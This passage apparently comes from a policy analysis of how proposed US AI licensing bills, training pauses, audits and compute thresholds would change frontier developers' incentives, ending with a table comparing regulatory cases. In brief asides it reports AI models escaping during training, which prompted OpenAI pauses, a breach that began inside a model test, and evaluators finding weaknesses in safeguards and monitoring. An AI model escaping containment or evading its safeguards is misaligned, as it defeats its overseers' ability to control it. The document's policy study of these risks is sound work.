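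A training pause would affect most of Anthropic's computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If that share stayed the same, stopping all of this work for 30 days would leave Anthropic paying about $3.8 billion for computing it could not use as planned.

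The developer owes these payments whether it obeys or not, so they don't belong on the left side of the formula by themselves. They matter because a company with flexible contracts could save on computing during a pause and offset some of its losses. Even Anthropic's more flexible deals, with xAI, mostly require 90 days' notice, so they would not help in a 30-day pause.

Fixed payments can also put a company in danger of default. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A company that may run out of money during a pause has less to fear from a large fine, since shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

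But Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so during a training pause it could earn money by moving some chips from training to customers. This would make a short pause cheaper than the $3.8 billion figure suggests, unless the order also stopped the company from selling its models, as the June export controls did.

The Common Dreams article proposes that Congress give a licensing authority the power to pause training regardless of what a developer's contracts say. The article doesn't say whether the developer or its supplier would pay for the chips during a pause. Congress could require future contracts to specify who pays. Suppliers would probably charge more for computing that a customer might have to stop using, but the developer would have one less reason to fight a pause.

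### Asking before or after the run

Officials will face less pressure if they decide before a developer has spent its money. Suppose, in another invented example, that a run costs $1 billion and should produce a model worth $3 billion:

Loss if officials refuse before the run: $3 billion − $1 billion = $2 billion

Loss if officials refuse after the run: $3 billion

The developer has 50% more to lose after the run than before it, which gives it more reason to hire lawyers and lobby politicians. It can also point to an existing model that customers are waiting for. An official who refuses a planned run disappoints far fewer people, because nobody has used the model yet.

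Officials who must decide before a training run have no model to test. Salvador's checkpoints are a compromise, since the developer has spent only part of the budget when officials see the first results, but the pressure to approve grows with each checkpoint as the developer spends more.

Developers also commit money long before training starts. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. By the time it applied to start a run, it might already owe billions of dollars for the chips. To decide before developers make their largest commitments, an authority would have to get involved when they sign contracts or design data centres, as British regulators do with high-containment laboratories.

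The evidence on timing is mixed. The government let Anthropic restore Fable after 18 days, which is consistent with the idea that officials find it hard to keep a finished product off the market. But Anthropic had added a new safeguard by then, which may also explain the decision. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finishing it, so developers will sometimes give up a completed model. However, OpenAI could keep training from the same base, so it didn't lose all the work that went into the model.

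### Security conditions

If a developer can't start training until inspectors approve its security, it has to pay for locks, monitoring and staff first. Every week of preparation delays the run, so managers have a reason to start preparing before they apply. Pathogen laboratories already work under this kind of rule. If inspectors check security only after training, managers can put off the expense and hope that nobody steals the model in the meantime.

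Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies because much of the cost is fixed. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The hypothetical $200 million compliance cost would be about 3% of that, but it would exceed the cost of training for a newcomer planning a $150 million run. Costs that grow with a company's size, such as the extra 20% of computation that OpenAI uses to monitor its models, are less of an obstacle to newcomers.

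Lawmakers can exempt small firms. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. It would also require officials to consider the burden on small businesses when they update these limits. But weights stolen from a small company can be as dangerous as those stolen from a large one, so a security rule that exempts firms by revenue leaves thieves an easier target.

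Security conditions also conflict with publishing a model's weights, because a developer can't protect or switch off copies on other people's computers. A strict rule would therefore ban publication, at least until officials were satisfied that the model was safe for anyone to have.

A poorly written rule could encourage developers to publish their models' weights. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that run a model and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means. A company that only published the weights might argue that it had no duty to keep a shutdown switch. The U.S. Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by explicitly treating an open-source release as deployment.

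Banning open weights would hurt the developers and businesses that use these models heavily. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. The same article cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, protecting a closed model from theft keeps its abilities from criminals for about four months, until they can download a similar open model. That could still give companies time to fix the software flaws that the model can find.

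There is evidence from pathogen research that security rules raise costs, but the scientists did not leave the field. The effects on new AI companies and open models can only be predicted, because no AI law has yet imposed these conditions before training.

### Downstream-use conditions

A developer whose permission to train depends on how customers use its models has a reason to find out who those customers are. The June controls had this effect on Anthropic, which changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' nationality.

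A developer can check its largest customers one by one, but it has to use automated systems to monitor the many smaller ones. About 250 customers paid Anthropic at least $10 million each in the year to September, according to Financial Express. Some people use Claude through other companies, and NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's checks on customers vary with how they get access. If a law tightened checks only on direct customers, criminals would move to whichever reseller had the weakest checks.

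Large customers pose a different problem, because the developer can't easily afford to lose them. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. A compliance officer who closed one of these accounts on suspicion would put far more revenue at risk than one who blocked a student.

A downstream-use condition can also reward a developer for not looking. Suppose a law imposes a $1 million fine for each serious misuse that comes to light. A developer with good monitoring finds and reports 200 cases. Another developer has the same kind of customers but doesn't monitor them, and outsiders discover only 10 cases:

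Fines with good monitoring: 200 × $1 million = $200 million

Fines with no monitoring: 10 × $1 million = $10 million

The careless developer saves $190 million as well as the cost of monitoring. Reporting deadlines can also give developers a reason not to monitor. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days after it "becomes aware" of an incident to report it, so a company that never noticed an incident would never have to report it.

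The bill partly corrects this. When setting a fine, officials would have to consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, and a company could escape punishment for a minor violation by correcting it within 30 days of discovery. A stronger approach would be to require monitoring, test whether it works, and fine a company more for failing to monitor than for a violation it found and reported.

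Developers sometimes look for misuse without such a law. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and it disclosed the attack. This is only one example, from one company. None of the AI cases shows a developer deliberately ignoring misuse to avoid a fine, although Texas A&M's failure to report an infection shows that institutions sometimes hide what they already know.

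### Auditor access

Giving auditors access encourages a company to keep proper records of its runs, tests and decisions, because auditors can't inspect records that don't exist. Outside examination has already had some effect at OpenAI, which said it had fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards. However, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act.

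Access and the criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill could also lead staff to put less in writing. If an engineer thinks a run may get out of control, a company lawyer may advise her to say so in person instead of by email. Her managers would still hear the warning, but an engineer who joined the project later would have no record of it.

Nobody appears to have measured this effect at an AI company. OpenAI kept its evaluators out of its internal messages. That protects the company without making employees censor themselves, but it leaves the evaluators no better informed.

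Automatic records are harder to avoid. A computer can log everything an AI system does, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express. A law could require developers to keep these logs and treat any unexplained gap as a violation. Auditors would still need to interview people, because a log won't include a conversation in which a manager decided to ignore a warning.

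Even complete records may not be enough. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Purser says that as models become more powerful, it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

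Under the AI Kill Switch Act, confidential information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws, which should make companies more willing to share it. But the Sunshine Project used such a law to expose the infection at Texas A&M after federal inspectors had missed it. If outsiders can't request the documents, the authority needs enough inspectors to find problems itself.

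### Races between developers

The value of a day's delay depends partly on what rivals do. In the first example, a developer that waited alone lost $1.7 billion. Suppose that if every developer waited, each would lose only $5 million a day, because nobody would get ahead:

$200 million + 30 × $5 million = $350 million

Companies that compete fiercely might support a common rule partly because it would also apply to their rivals. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt similar ones. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

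A common rule does not make cheating less tempting. A developer that secretly trains while the others wait gains a month's lead, which could be worth as much as the month it would have lost by waiting alone. So developers may sincerely want the rule and still need an authority that can catch them breaking it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes mathematically how safety rules affect an AI provider and the competing firms that build products on its model. When the provider invests less in safety than would be best for the industry, the firms would together be willing to pay it to invest more. In this analysis, a rule requiring safe products never reduces anyone's safety investment and can increase the provider's. But when competition is severe, an overly demanding rule might make the overall outcome worse.

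*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines a similar arrangement, in which a general developer builds the technology and specialists then adapt it. It finds that a weak safety minimum applied only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Without a rule, the developer contributes six units of safety and the specialist adds two, making eight. The government then requires the finished product to have at least seven. The developer knows that the specialist must bring the total to seven however little the developer contributes, so it cuts its own contribution to three. The specialist adds only the four units needed to comply, and the total falls from eight to seven.

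The two papers make different assumptions, and neither proves how real companies would behave. The second result is still a good reason not to put all the duties on firms that build applications. ControlAI's separate licence for those firms would be safer if the original developer also had to meet a strict minimum standard.

There is better evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises, since Anthropic gave it as a reason for weakening its own.

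### Who gains from a pause

A pause on new models would protect companies that already have good ones on sale. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, people could keep using a covered model already on the market, but a newcomer could not finish and launch a competing one, and its investors might not be willing to wait out the pause.

A pause could be very profitable for existing companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent only $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of its other computing spending went to training, research and internal use. If a pause let it stop paying for that work without losing sales to rivals, its profits would rise sharply, although fixed contracts would prevent it from saving much of that money at first.

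Foreign competition would also limit the benefit to existing companies. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. An American pause would not stop Moonshot from improving its models, so American companies could lose customers to it even though no new American rival could appear. A treaty that included China would protect the existing companies much better, so there is reason to be a little suspicious when those companies support one.

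No country has paused all frontier training, so these effects are only predicted. A pause could limit them by exempting small developers or by ending on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it.

### Officials who give in or refuse too much

A regulator that deals with the same few companies every year may come to see things their way, because it needs their technical knowledge and its staff may hope to work for them later. This is called regulatory capture. A related problem arises when auditors depend on the companies they audit. The clearest evidence comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more truthfully when factories no longer chose and paid them.

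Politicians can also be too close to a company. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November during a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. He got his job back 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump's administration also controlled Nvidia's chip sales to China. This doesn't prove that officials treated Nvidia leniently, but an AI licensing authority under the president's control could face similar suspicions.

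Officials can also be too cautious, because everyone will know who approved a model that causes a disaster, while nobody may ever find out that a blocked model would have helped to cure a disease. The long wait for new drugs in 1980 is consistent with this, although staff shortages can also cause delays.

The effect of a slow or overworked office depends on the bill. Under Romney's bill, a developer could go ahead if the office did nothing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask officials to reconsider a shutdown, but the shutdown would continue in the meantime, and the request would fail automatically if officials didn't answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court.

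### Runs just below the threshold

A threshold gives developers a reason to stay slightly below it. In the first example, approval costs $1.7 billion in money and lost time. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid this cost by making the run about 1% smaller, which would hardly affect the model. A developer that needed ten times as much computation could not avoid approval this way.

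The threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be easy to plan around, because it would stay the same until Congress approved a new definition. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials update their definition every year, but its threshold is $100 million of computing at market prices. The amount of computation this buys rises as chips get cheaper. At an invented price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, and 10^15 operations a second:

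Chip-hours: $100 million / $2 = 50 million

Computation: 50 million × 3,600 × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

If the price fell to $1 an hour, the threshold would double to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials would have to keep lowering the dollar figure to offset falling prices, and lower it further as training methods improved.

Companies might also escape a rule by changing how they describe their work. The AI Kill Switch Act does not count incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A company could argue that such a breach was not covered, and it would have a reason to classify more of its risky work as testing. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in committee, so Congress could close this gap before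 passing it.

None of the cases shows a developer shrinking or relabelling a run to avoid a rule, but the incentive to do so is strong enough that lawmakers should expect it. Salvador's power to call in projects just below the threshold would help counter it.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table lists only observed behaviour. The bills and the treaty draft have no entries there because none is in force.

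| Case | Main conditions | Enforcement | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Tests before human trials and before sale | Refusal or withdrawal of approval | Companies paid for trials before approval but finished many promised trials late |
| Dangerous pathogens | Secure site, vetted staff, approved transfers, inspections | Fines, suspension, prison for lying | Research continued at higher cost; Texas A&M concealed an infection for a year |
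| Gain-of-function research | Pause on federal funding, later replaced by case-by-case review | Loss of federal funding | The pause stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later got exemptions; Boston University paid for a later experiment itself |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Yearly outside audit | Fines or closure of factories | Auditors reported more truthfully, and factories polluted less, when factories did not choose or pay the auditors |
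| June 2026 export controls | Licence before giving foreigners access | Order with immediate effect | Anthropic withdrew two models and added a safeguard; OpenAI limited its next launch |
| Company rules | Security, monitoring and tests chosen by the company | Mostly the company itself | OpenAI paused training twice after escapes and cancelled a release; Anthropic weakened its promise to pause |
| EU and state AI laws | Safety plans, incident reports, and security duties in the EU | Fines; the EU can also order a model's withdrawal | The EU has requested information from developers, but it is too early to see a change in training |
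| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government testing, with code, data and weights on request | At least $1 million a day | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause on large runs, then federal approval | Prison, forfeiture, dissolution | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework, audits, incident reports | Daily fines and emergency orders | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down, incident reports | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | None |
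| MIRI treaty draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval and monitoring below it | Inspections, sanctions, attacks on data centres | None |
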